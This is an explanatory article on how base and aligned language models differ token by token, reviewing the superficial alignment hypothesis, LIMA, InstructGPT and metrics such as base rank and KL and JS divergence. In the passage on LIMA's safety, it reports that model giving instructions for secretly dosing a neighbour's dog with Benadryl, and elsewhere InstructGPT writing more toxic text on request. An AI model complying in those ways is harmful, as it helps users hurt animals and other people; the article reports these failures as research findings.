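# Where base and aligned language models differ token by token, and what this shows about alignment

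## Base models, aligned models and the superficial alignment hypothesis

A large language model takes a piece of text and computes how likely each unit in its vocabulary is to come next. Developers usually build one in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next unit well across a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model. They then train the base model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces an aligned model, the kind used in chat products. The two models share nearly all of their vocabulary, so a researcher can give both the same text and compare the probabilities they compute.

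Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared several pairs of models this way and found that the base and aligned versions rank the same token first at most positions in a response. They read the result as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to answer in. The hypothesis predates their measurements by a few months and was first based on a quite different kind of evidence.

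### Tokens and decoding

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. In the models that Lin and colleagues studied, "Remember" begins with the token "Rem". For any text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. To write a response, the software computes this distribution, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. It never revises earlier tokens, so each one remains part of the input for all the later ones.

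There are several ways to pick the next token from a model's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and the model assigns probability 0.6 to "George", 0.3 to "the" and 0.1 to "a". (These numbers are invented, and a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens.) Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so every run continues with "George". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about three runs in ten continue with "the".

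Most systems that sample also shift probability towards the more likely tokens. A temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 0.7, the three probabilities become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. Nucleus sampling then keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps "George" and "the" and drops "a".

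The choice between greedy decoding and sampling affects which differences a comparison of two models can detect. If a second model gave "George" a probability of 0.95, both models would produce "George" at this position under greedy decoding, but under sampling the first would produce another token much more often than the second. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, for reproducibility.

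### What a base model does with a question

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into an aligned model, InstructGPT. Its starting point is that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example reported in Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (2022). Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well write more requests of the same sort, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. As Leike put it in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." On such a page, the request could easily be one item in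 a list of writing prompts.

When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a French instruction to write a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story prompts, also in French. When they gave it a short piece of code and asked what the list C was for, it produced four multiple-choice options without answering the question. They chose the prompts to show these behaviors but did not select among the outputs. Lin and colleagues group base model behaviors into four types: repeating the question, inventing further questions, adding context around the question, and answering it in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

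Newer and larger base models do it too. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the line about the president in 2006 to Llama 3.1 405B Base. The model correctly continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and plant breeders' rights, and finished with calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an aligned model built on that base, stopped after a two-sentence answer.

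In that example the base model had the fact but did not present it in the right manner. The code question also suggests this, since GPT-3 answered it about half the time. Other failures involve more than manner. When asked what happens to a pumpkin in the path of a fast cannonball, GPT-3 wrote that the pumpkin, being a strong magnet, would pull the cannonball in. InstructGPT replied that nobody can accurately predict the outcome, listed some factors, and gave the plain answer, that the pumpkin explodes, only at the end of a list of possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it learned to hedge because their instructions to raters favoured humility. Alignment removed the nonsense here but introduced a habit of hedging.

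### What alignment training adds

The InstructGPT recipe became the model for much of what followed. Its first step is supervised fine-tuning: people write good responses to prompts, about 13,000 prompts in this case, and the developers train the base model to predict those responses. For a prompt *q* and a written response with tokens $o_1, o_2, \dots$, training lowers

$$-\sum_t \log P(o_t \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}),$$

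and so raises the probability of each token of the response, given everything before it. This is the same next-token objective as in pretraining, on a much smaller and more particular body of text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Lambert stresses that fine-tuning works token by token, whereas RLHF scores whole responses and also gives the model examples of what to avoid. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, such as the result of a sum. The resulting models are called reasoning models.

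Human raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. Yet the final training runs for the largest InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the model, suggests on the basis of this ratio that the process "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompts alone could not easily bring out. This is an early form of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which was named more than a year later.

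In this research, "alignment" means training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In AI safety the word often covers much more, up to whether a system shares human values. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The roughly 40 contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Even in the narrow sense, following instructions can conflict with refusing harmful requests. InstructGPT usually followed instructions that could lead to harm, and when a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) write "adapted" where others write "aligned"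 to avoid confusion with the safety literature. Finding that alignment in this sense is shallow or deep does not settle whether a model's goals are good.

### LIMA and the original hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that models learn their knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". From this, they made the testable prediction that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

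"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, without RLHF. The researchers chose 750 of the examples from sources such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and wrote or edited the other 250. They varied the prompts as widely as possible but kept the responses in one helpful, uniform style.

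Zhou and colleagues then had crowd workers compare LIMA's responses with those of five other systems on 300 new prompts. The workers rated LIMA's response as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 (the state of the art at the time, according to the paper), 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat Alpaca 65B, which they trained from the same LLaMa on 52,000 examples. They also graded 50 of LIMA's responses by hand and found that 25 were excellent and 6 failed to do what the prompt asked.

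Some of the smaller experiments are more informative than the headline result. Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMa on up to sixteen times more data of the same kind did not improve the quality of its responses, while filtering the data for quality and style clearly did. LIMA, which had seen no dialogues in training, lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test chats. When Zhou and colleagues retrained it with 30 example dialogues added, the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. They took this as a sign that the model had the ability to converse before the dialogues were added. The result fits their hypothesis well, but it equally shows how much a few examples can change a model's behavior.

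LIMA was weaker at refusing harmful requests. Only 13 of its training prompts had any malicious or toxic element. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when that intent was implicit. For example, when a user asked how to put something in a neighbour's dog's food without leaving a trace, LIMA gave instructions for using Benadryl. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak response.

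### Why the evidence was indirect

LIMA was a striking result in 2023, and the idea has lasted. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes it as a "dominant perspective" on what fine-tuning does. Lambert is more skeptical, writing that many early papers offered limited fine-tuning as an approximate substitute for RLHF, and that later work has repeatedly shown that developers cannot easily do without RLHF and related methods.

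Lin and colleagues accept LIMA as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis but call it "indirect", because it does not show where or when alignment changes a model's behaviour. The hypothesis is about which stage of training knowledge comes from, but Zhou and colleagues measured how much people liked the finished responses of a model tuned on few examples. A small training set also does not guarantee a small change to the model, since their fine-tuning went through the 1,000 examples several times and could adjust weights throughout the model.

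The human study also did not compare LIMA with the untuned LLaMa, so it could not show what the 1,000 examples had changed. Four of the five rival systems were built on base models pretrained by other companies, so LIMA's wins and losses against them reflect the quality of both the base models and the alignment. Only Alpaca shared LIMA's base model, and that comparison is between two fine-tuned models.

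The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* criticizes the LIMA results as unusually sparse, with no benchmark tests, and counts this against the corollary. The missing tests are only weak evidence that the corollary is false, but they do matter for the hypothesis itself, which is about knowledge and capabilities that a preference vote measures only loosely.

The LIMA paper also gives a reason not to read too much into token probabilities, since a model can evidently get worse at predicting tokens while its answers get better. Perplexity rises when a model gives lower probability to the text that actually comes next, so developers normally want it low. As LIMA's training went on, its perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose while ChatGPT's grades for its responses improved. Zhou and colleagues ended up choosing the final version by hand.

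Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute much of the later disagreement over the hypothesis to the lack of a precise definition, and researchers have since proposed several. Lin and colleagues instead asked which token the base model would pick next partway through an aligned model's response. If it nearly always picks the same token as the aligned model, alignment changes only a few tokens, though that leaves open whether the change is small.

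The moon landing example shows why counting the tokens that differ can't settle whether alignment is superficial. InstructGPT's reply, as Axios printed it, is about thirty tokens long and begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". The continuation that Leike expected from GPT-3 begins with "Please". Suppose that GPT-3, given the word "People", would have written the rest of InstructGPT's sentence. A token-by-token comparison would then find that the models differ at only one position in about thirty, even though GPT-3's unaided reply would have been entirely different.

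## Comparing two models at every token position

In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the aligned model writes an answer, and the base model then receives that answer one token at a time instead of writing its own.

### Replaying the aligned model's answer

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the question to the aligned model and let it answer with greedy decoding. Save its next-token distribution at every position.
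2. For position *t*, give the base model the question and the first *t* − 1 tokens of that answer, and compute its next-token distribution.
3. Sort the base model's tokens from most to least probable and find the aligned model's token in the list. Its place is the base rank.
4. Do this for every position in the answer.

In symbols, let $q$ be the question, $o_1, o_2, \dots$ the aligned model's answer, and $x_t$ the question followed by $o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}$. Leaving ties aside, the base rank is one more than the number of tokens that the base model finds likelier than $o_t$:

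$$\eta_t = 1 + \#\{v : P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x_t) > P_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid x_t)\}.$$

Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if its base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3. They say the base model is still likely to produce a marginal token when sampling, but rather unlikely to produce a shifted one.

At each position, the base model is given the tokens the aligned model has already written, even where it would have chosen different ones. If the base model favours "The" where the aligned model wrote "Sure", this counts as one disagreement, and the comparison continues from "Sure". Each position is therefore a separate test of a single token, and a disagreement at one position doesn't change the text at later ones.

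### Eight tokens worked through

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the aligned model answers "Sure! Australia's capital is Canberra." The table gives invented probabilities for each token of that answer.

| Position | Aligned model's token | Probability in aligned model | Probability in base model | Base model's top token | Base rank | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure | 0.80 | 0.01 | The (0.30) | 12 | shifted |
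| 2 | ! | 0.85 | 0.04 | , (0.90) | 2 | marginal |
| 3 | Australia | 0.55 | 0.11 | The (0.38) | 4 | shifted |
| 4 | 's | 0.97 | 0.82 | 's | 1 | unshifted |
| 5 | capital | 0.98 | 0.90 | capital | 1 | unshifted |
| 6 | is | 0.96 | 0.88 | is | 1 | unshifted |
| 7 | Canberra | 0.99 | 0.93 | Canberra | 1 | unshifted |
| 8 | . | 0.90 | 0.40 | . | 1 | unshifted |

Five of the eight positions are unshifted (62.5%), one is marginal (12.5%) and two are shifted (25%). In real chat answers, which are much longer, the unshifted share is usually higher.

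A token's class does not closely match its probability under the base model. At position 2, the base model gives a comma nearly all the probability, and the exclamation mark ranks second with only 0.04. At position 3, it spreads the probability over several ways to start a sentence, and "Australia" ranks fourth with 0.11. Sampling from the base model at these positions would produce "Australia" almost three times as often as the exclamation mark, yet "Australia" counts as shifted and the exclamation mark as marginal.

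### Base probability, KL divergence and JS divergence

The simplest remedy is to record the probability itself, $P_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid x_t)$, which Lin and colleagues report alongside base rank. For the full stop at position 8, suppose both models put all their probability on three tokens. The aligned model gives 0.90 to the full stop, 0.08 to a comma and 0.02 to "and", while the base model gives them 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The position is unshifted, but when sampled, the base model would continue the sentence six times in ten, and the aligned model only one time in ten.

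Base probability still concerns only one token. KL divergence takes in the whole distribution:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{align}} \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}) = \sum_v P_{\text{align}}(v)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{align}}(v)}{P_{\text{base}}(v)}.$$

For each token it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then averages these logarithms with the aligned model's probabilities as weights. At the full stop it comes to

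$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.40} + 0.08\ln\frac{0.08}{0.35} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.25} \approx 0.56.$$

In an example from Lin and colleagues' online demonstration, Llama 2's chat model was asked who created Superman and answered that they were two American comic book "artists and writers". At the position where it chose "artists", the chat model gave that word a probability of 48.35% and "writers" 45.42%. The base model gave "writers" 58.21%, a fragment of another word 16.42% and "artists" 13.19%, so "artists" has base rank 3 and the position is marginal. The KL sum over the four tokens that appear in both models' top five is about 0.44, which is less than at the invented full stop, even though that position counts as unshifted. The difference in meaning is also slight, since the models differ over which of two true descriptions to put first.

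KL divergence has two awkward properties. It depends on the order of the models: swapping them at the full stop gives 0.82 instead of 0.56. It also has no upper limit. If the base model gave "Sure" a probability of one in a million at position 1, that token alone would add about 11 to the sum, and a few positions like it could dominate an average over a whole answer. JS divergence avoids both problems by comparing each model with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac12(P_{\text{align}} + P_{\text{base}})$:

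$$D_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{align}} \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{base}} \,\|\, M).$$

At the full stop, $M$ assigns the three tokens probabilities of 0.65, 0.215 and 0.135. The two KL terms are about 0.176 and 0.130, so the JS divergence, their average, is about 0.15. Swapping the two models does not change the JS divergence, which is at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

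Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, chose JS divergence for these reasons when they compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. At around 30% of the positions where the JS divergence was above 0.1, their threshold for a large change, the trained model's top token was already the base model's top token. Under Lin and colleagues' classes, all of these positions would count as unshifted, like the full stop in the example.

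That gap matters mainly under sampling, since greedy decoding would produce the same token from both models. A divergence reduces the difference between two distributions to a single number, which doesn't show which token gained probability or whether the top one changed, so many researchers report ranks and divergences together.

### Choices that change the result

The cut-off at rank 3 is a convention, and *Think Outside the Policy* treats it as an adjustable "small threshold". Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, use only two classes and call a position "alignment-related" when the base rank is above 3, which groups marginal positions with unshifted ones. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) counts two models as agreeing only when both would pick the same token greedily. In the Australia example, the models disagree at 25% of positions under the *Nudging* rule and at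 37.5% under the same-token rule. Raising the *Nudging* cut-off to rank 5 would lower the first figure to 12.5%. Of the three classes, only the unshifted one has a share that does not depend on the cut-off, so that share is the safest to compare across papers.

Greedy decoding makes base rank easy to interpret. The aligned model always outputs its own most probable token, so two identical models would agree at every position. With sampling, even an exact copy of the base model would produce "Australia" at position 3 in about one run in nine, and the position would then count as shifted. In the Superman answer, sampling would produce "writers" almost as often as "artists", so that position would switch between unshifted and marginal from run to run.

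Some methods avoid this problem. Meng and colleagues sampled their text but computed base ranks for the trained model's top token, even when sampling had drawn a different one. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) defines a rank shift as the difference between a token's ranks in the two models, so a token ranked fourth in both has a shift of zero.

The two models receive the same question in different prompt templates. The definition of $x_t$ suggests that they read identical text, but Lin and colleagues explain in an appendix that this is a simplification. Llama 2's chat model gets its official template, which in the Superman example includes a long instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful content. The base model gets only a short template with one heading for the query and another for the answer. Some of the politeness and caution attributed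 to training could therefore come from the chat model's instruction.

The base model's template also affects the count, probably in the other direction. Lin and colleagues chose the one that worked best at getting base models to answer at all. A heading that introduces an answer makes an answer more likely, and without one the base model might well have predicted another question at position 1. Giving both models identical text would not be neutral either, because a base model has not been trained on chat templates. The fairest approach would be to repeat the comparison with several templates and see how much the shares change.

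Many comparisons also use only part of each distribution, because storing the full vocabulary's probabilities at every position takes a lot of memory. Meng and colleagues computed most of their divergences on distributions that nucleus sampling had cut to the top tokens, with a threshold of 0.7. At the full stop in the example, the aligned model would keep only the full stop, while the base model would keep the full stop and the comma, rescaled to 0.53 and 0.47. The JS divergence rises from 0.15 to 0.20. The KL divergence of the base model from the aligned one becomes infinite, because the comma has probability zero in the aligned model.

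At "capital", both models would keep only that token, and the difference between 0.98 and 0.90 would become zero. So truncation can enlarge some differences and erase others. Meng and colleagues argue that truncated distributions reflect what the models would produce under those sampling settings. They also repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and again found large changes at only a small share of positions.

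*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) truncates much more heavily. Its KL divergence covers only the fine-tuned model's ten highest-scoring candidates for the first token of the answer, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. This leaves out any probability that the base model puts on other tokens. In the Australia example, the models differ most at the first token, so a first-token measure would not represent the answer as a whole.

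To find where in an answer the differences fall, researchers must also decide how to line up answers of different lengths. Lin and colleagues average over all answers at the first token, the second token and so on. This suits chat answers, but with chains of reasoning, token 200 may be the end of one and the opening of another. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) therefore divides each text into 100 equal stretches and averages within them, and Meng and colleagues likewise express position as a fraction of the text's length. The fractional method is better for comparing endings, but it blurs the first few tokens of a long text, where a refusal or greeting would be.

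### Who writes the text

All the measurements so far depend on a text that one of the models wrote, and a different text could give different numbers for the same two models. When the aligned model writes the text, the comparison covers only contexts that model produces. Meng and colleagues describe the trained model's text as a reference path and measure how the base model would have to change to follow it.

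This complicates comparisons between training methods. Meng and colleagues tested models trained with two reinforcement-learning recipes. Each model wrote its own text, so a difference in their results could come partly from the texts. To track changes during a single training run, they compared every intermediate version of the model with the base model on the same answers, all written by the final version.

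One can instead let the base model write the text and check which token the aligned model would have chosen at each position. Suppose the base model answers the Australia question with "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and then, like the Llama model in Lambert's example, continues with other material, in this case a question about New Zealand. The models differ at "The", since the aligned model prefers "Sure", and then probably agree until the full stop. After that they differ sharply, because the aligned model would end its answer and the base model starts a new question.

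Replaying the aligned model's answer would largely miss this failure. The answer stops after "Canberra.", so the replay could record at most one disagreement, over the hidden marker that ends a response, and would not count the unwanted question. Scoring along the base model's text cannot show whether the base model would have given the right city after "Sure!", because that text doesn't contain that opening.

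Replaying the aligned model's text through the base model tests whether the base model could continue a good answer, which gives evidence about whether the knowledge in that answer was already there after pretraining. Scoring the base model's text with the aligned model shows where the base model's answer departs from what the aligned model would have written, which is more useful for correcting the base model as it writes.

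*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines where base models go wrong on mathematics problems. For this reason, a base model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote the solutions, and a reasoning model with 8 billion scored them. Lin and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining, so differences between them come from alignment training or the templates. In Shen, Sheng and colleagues' comparison, the differences also reflect the reasoning model's much greater size.

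Their main score is the cross-entropy between the two distributions,

$$-\sum_v P_{\text{base}}(v)\,\ln P_{\text{reason}}(v),$$

which is high when the base model puts probability on tokens that the reasoning model considers unlikely. It is also high when the base model is simply undecided, because it equals the KL divergence of the base model from the reasoning model plus the entropy of the base model's own distribution (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are). With the numbers from the full stop in the example, the cross-entropy is 1.90, of which 1.08 is entropy and 0.82 is disagreement. Two identical models would still score 1.08 there. Shen and colleagues report that their high-scoring positions tend to be ones where the base model is uncertain, and some of that overlap follows directly from the formula.

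The score carries information beyond the base model's uncertainty. Shen and colleagues averaged the 100 highest scores in each solution to predict whether the final answer was wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a wrong solution had a higher average than a correct one about 85% of the time, compared with 82% when they used entropy alone. On MATH500, a harder set, the figures were 77% and 72%. They could not have made this kind of prediction by replaying the reasoning model's text, because the base model would never reach a final answer of its own.

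## Which tokens shift in chat models

Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's aligned version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 800 ordinary requests and 200 prompts from collections meant to provoke harmful answers. They then ran its answers through the base model. On average, 77.7% of the tokens in these answers were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal.

They also compared Vicuna with the same Llama 2 base model, and Mistral-7B-Instruct with its base model, Mistral 7B. All of these models have 7 billion parameters. Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF.

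| Base model | Aligned model | Alignment training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama-2-7b-chat | fine-tuning and RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B v1.5 | fine-tuning | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | fine-tuning | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

Lin and colleagues give the share of shifted tokens as 5% to 7% in one passage and 5% to 8% in their conclusion. The second range is the better summary, because the figures in their chart, which the table uses, run from 4.8% to 7.8%.

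The Llama 2 base model's top token differed from the chat model's at 22.3% of positions, counting marginal ones. The chat model's answers in the same study averaged 247 words, and answers have more tokens than words, so an average answer contains more than 50 places where the base model, decoding greedily, would have chosen a different token. At around 20 or more of these places, the chat model's token was not among the base model's top three.

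Llama-2-7b-chat differs from the Llama 2 base model more than Vicuna does. RLHF may explain the gap, but the two aligned models also had different fine-tuning data and use different prompt templates, so these figures can't show whether RLHF is the cause.

### What the shifted tokens do

For each pair, Lin and colleagues list the tokens that shifted most often. Many of them shape an answer's tone or layout, and the paper calls these stylistic tokens. The table groups the main kinds by their effect on the text that follows. Words in brackets show how a token usually continues.

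| Kind | Examples | Effect on the text that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | Hello, Thank (you), Great (question), glad | Opens the answer politely, often with a stock phrase |
| List openers | Here (are some), including (:), 1 (.) | Commits the answer to several items |
| Contrast words | However, Instead | Turns to a caution or an alternative |
| Apologies and refusals | sorry, apolog(ize), cannot, must point (out) | Declines the request or corrects its premise |
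| Additions | Additionally | Adds a point where the answer could have stopped |
| Closing reminders | Rem(ember) | Starts a final summary of points to bear in mind |
| End marker | a hidden token | Stops the answer |

A token can carry little information and still affect how much information comes after it. Suppose a user asks for types of renewable energy. An answer that begins with "Solar" may end after five names separated by commas, while one that begins with "Here are some common types:" leads into a numbered list with room to explain each item. Given that opening, the base model is also likely to write a list.

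*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) supports the idea that small formatting tokens affect content. It stopped seven instruction-tuned models from using simple tokens such as commas or colons, then had GPT-4o compare their answers with unrestricted ones. Every model's answers became less comprehensive, and the loss was larger for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (34.7%) than for an 8-billion-parameter one (25.9%). Some of the loss probably comes from awkward sentences, though, because commas also serve a grammatical purpose.

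The end marker comes first in all three of Lin and colleagues' lists. This fits with base models' tendency to run on after an answer, but the set-up probably exaggerates the shift. The base model's template opens the answer with three backticks, which often mark the start of a block of text, so a base model that has finished its answer is likely to write three closing backticks. The end marker would then rank low even if the base model also predicted that the answer was over.

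The lists are also weaker evidence about content than they look, because "however" can appear in an answer on any subject, while a word about dog breeds appears only in answers about dogs. If alignment changed one factual word in each of the 1,000 answers, probably none of those words would shift often enough to appear on the lists. Lin and colleagues conclude from the lists and individual examples that most shifts involve stylistic tokens, but they don't report what share of the shifts is stylistic.

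Some of the cautious vocabulary may come from the test conditions. One in five prompts was malicious, so the models had many occasions to apologize or refuse. The system prompt, the standing instruction in a chat model's template, also seems to have influenced the vocabulary. Llama-2-7b-chat's system prompt includes an instruction to give "socially unbiased" responses, and "soci", the first piece of "socially", is on that model's list. The Mistral-7B-Instruct list contains "truth", "fair", "care", "respect" and "prejud", which look more like system prompt wording than conversational habits.

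After the end marker and "cannot", Vicuna's list continues with the common sentence openers "As", "To", "Here", "There" and "One". "Thank" and "Hello", which are near the top of the Llama-2-7b-chat list, are missing from the part of Vicuna's list that Lin and colleagues print. Since both models were fine-tuned from the same base model, the tokens that shift must depend on the alignment training and the prompt as well as on the base model.

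### The Chihuahua answer

To show where knowledge comes from, Lin and colleagues use the question "What breed dog is the smallest?" Llama-2-7b-chat opens with "Thank you for asking! The", then names the Chihuahua and gives its weight and length. "Thank" is one of the tokens that shift most often. "Chihuahua" and most of the words about the dog's size are unshifted, meaning the base model would also have chosen them.

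The base model can write the answer fluently when it receives the question followed only by "Thank you for asking! The", which contains no information about dogs. It must therefore have learned the fact in pretraining, and alignment training supplied the polite phrase that leads into it. The phrase seems to be a habit unrelated to the subject, since the aligned model also began its answer about Superman's creators with "Thank you for asking!"

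The evidence is strongest for the name of the breed. When the base model predicts the dog's weight, its context already includes "Chihuahua" from the chat model's answer, so agreement on the weight shows only that the base model can describe a Chihuahua once the breed is given. This matters little here because the breed was unshifted too. But if the key word in an answer had shifted, the facts after it could all be unshifted and the base model might still have given a different answer on its own.

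Another example from Lin and colleagues shows alignment changing a factual answer. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B-Instruct said it had not, while the base model, Mistral 7B, correctly named Meta Platforms when prompted with a few worked examples. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning can make a model forget what it learned in pretraining. The error starts with a single token, "No" instead of "Yes", and a count of positions gives this token the same weight as a "Hello".

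### How the difference shrinks along an answer

Lin and colleagues averaged three measures over the 1,000 answers at each position, and all three show the models moving closer together as an answer goes on. KL divergence falls. The base model's probability for the chat model's token rises, and can be close to 1 by the end. Base rank drops fastest, with an average below 5 soon after the fifth token. (Their plot numbers ranks from 0, so its values are one lower than the base rank defined earlier.)

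An average rank is sensitive to extreme values. If the chat model's token ranked first in 999 answers and 4,001st in one, the average at that position would be 5 instead of 1. An average below 5 after the opening therefore means that the chat model rarely picks a token to which the base model gives a very low probability.

The replay itself probably causes much of the decline. At the first position the base model has read only the question and its template. At position 50 it has also read 49 tokens written by an assistant, and pretraining teaches a model to continue text the way it began. Lin and colleagues similarly write that base models behave very much like aligned ones when given a suitable prefix.

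Answer length may add to the effect. Only long answers have a 300th token, and many of them are probably lists, whose layout is easy to predict after the first few items. The end marker also shifts often, but averaging by position hides this because answers stop at different points.

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* reports the same decline in disagreement between an instruction-following model and its base model, although reasoning models behave differently. The paper also averages disagreement by token position within the sentence. For the instruction-following model, disagreement was spread fairly evenly across the sentence.

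That result seems at odds with Lin and colleagues' lists, which are full of sentence openers such as "However", "Here" and "Additionally". If these words accounted for most of the disagreement, it should be concentrated at the beginnings of sentences. The different counting rules may explain this, since the same-token rule also counts marginal positions, which were almost twice as common as shifted ones in the Llama 2 pair. Many marginal differences could be mid-sentence choices between two reasonable words, like "artists" and "writers" in the Superman answer. If so, alignment makes large changes at a few openings and small changes to word choice throughout.

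### Other kinds of training shift other tokens

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, made the same count after continued pretraining on medical or mathematical text, a different kind of training that adds specialist knowledge to a model. Their method, also called ADEPT, copies the layers that matter least for the model's general performance and trains only the copies. They used MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, to compare the models before and after this training. The comparison for the medical model covered 645,496 tokens.

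After ADEPT training on medical text, 2.18% of positions shifted, and the shifted tokens were largely medical, such as "prescription", "diagnosis" and "diabetes". After training on mathematical text, 1.24% shifted, and the shifted tokens included "theorem" and "equation". Specialist training can therefore shift tokens that carry content. This suggests that the lists from chat models are stylistic because of what chat training teaches, not because the measurement picks out stylistic words after any kind of training.

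Zhang and colleagues also continued pretraining in the ordinary way, updating all the weights. On medical text this shifted 5.61% of positions and left 75.59% unshifted. The tokens that shifted most had no clear subject and included "CIF", "Registered", "median" and a marker that ends a chat turn, so shifted tokens do not always reflect the subject of the training text. The list also depends on how tokens are ranked. Zhang and colleagues ranked them by how far they had climbed in the model's ordering, which favours a rare word that made one large jump over a common word that shifted often.

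The ADEPT results also give reason to doubt that a small share of shifted positions means training added little knowledge. Every base model that Zhang and colleagues trained with ADEPT on medical text improved on all three of their medical tests. For instance, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 66.3% to 69.2% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Yet the 2.18% of positions that shifted is less than half the share in any of Lin and colleagues' chat pairs. Most MMLU questions have nothing to do with medicine, which keeps the count low. The share in the chat comparison could be low for a similar reason, since about 40% of the prompts concerned everyday life and few may have called for anything alignment added.

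The training method also strongly affects how many tokens shift. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' classes to models trained for reasoning, using reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%, close to the figures for the chat models. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, left 95.1% unshifted and shifted only 0.2%.

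### Chat models since 2023

No one seems to have published a count of shifted tokens for a chat model from 2025 or 2026. The best-known figures still come from three 7-billion-parameter models released in 2023. Current chat models are often much larger and go through longer and more varied training, so their share of shifted tokens could be higher or lower.

Recent research on how alignment changes a model's writing mostly uses measures other than token shifts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on question-answering benchmarks. The instruction-tuned versions gave longer explanations for their answers on every benchmark. In a token-by-token comparison, this change would show up only in the end marker and perhaps in tokens like "Additionally".

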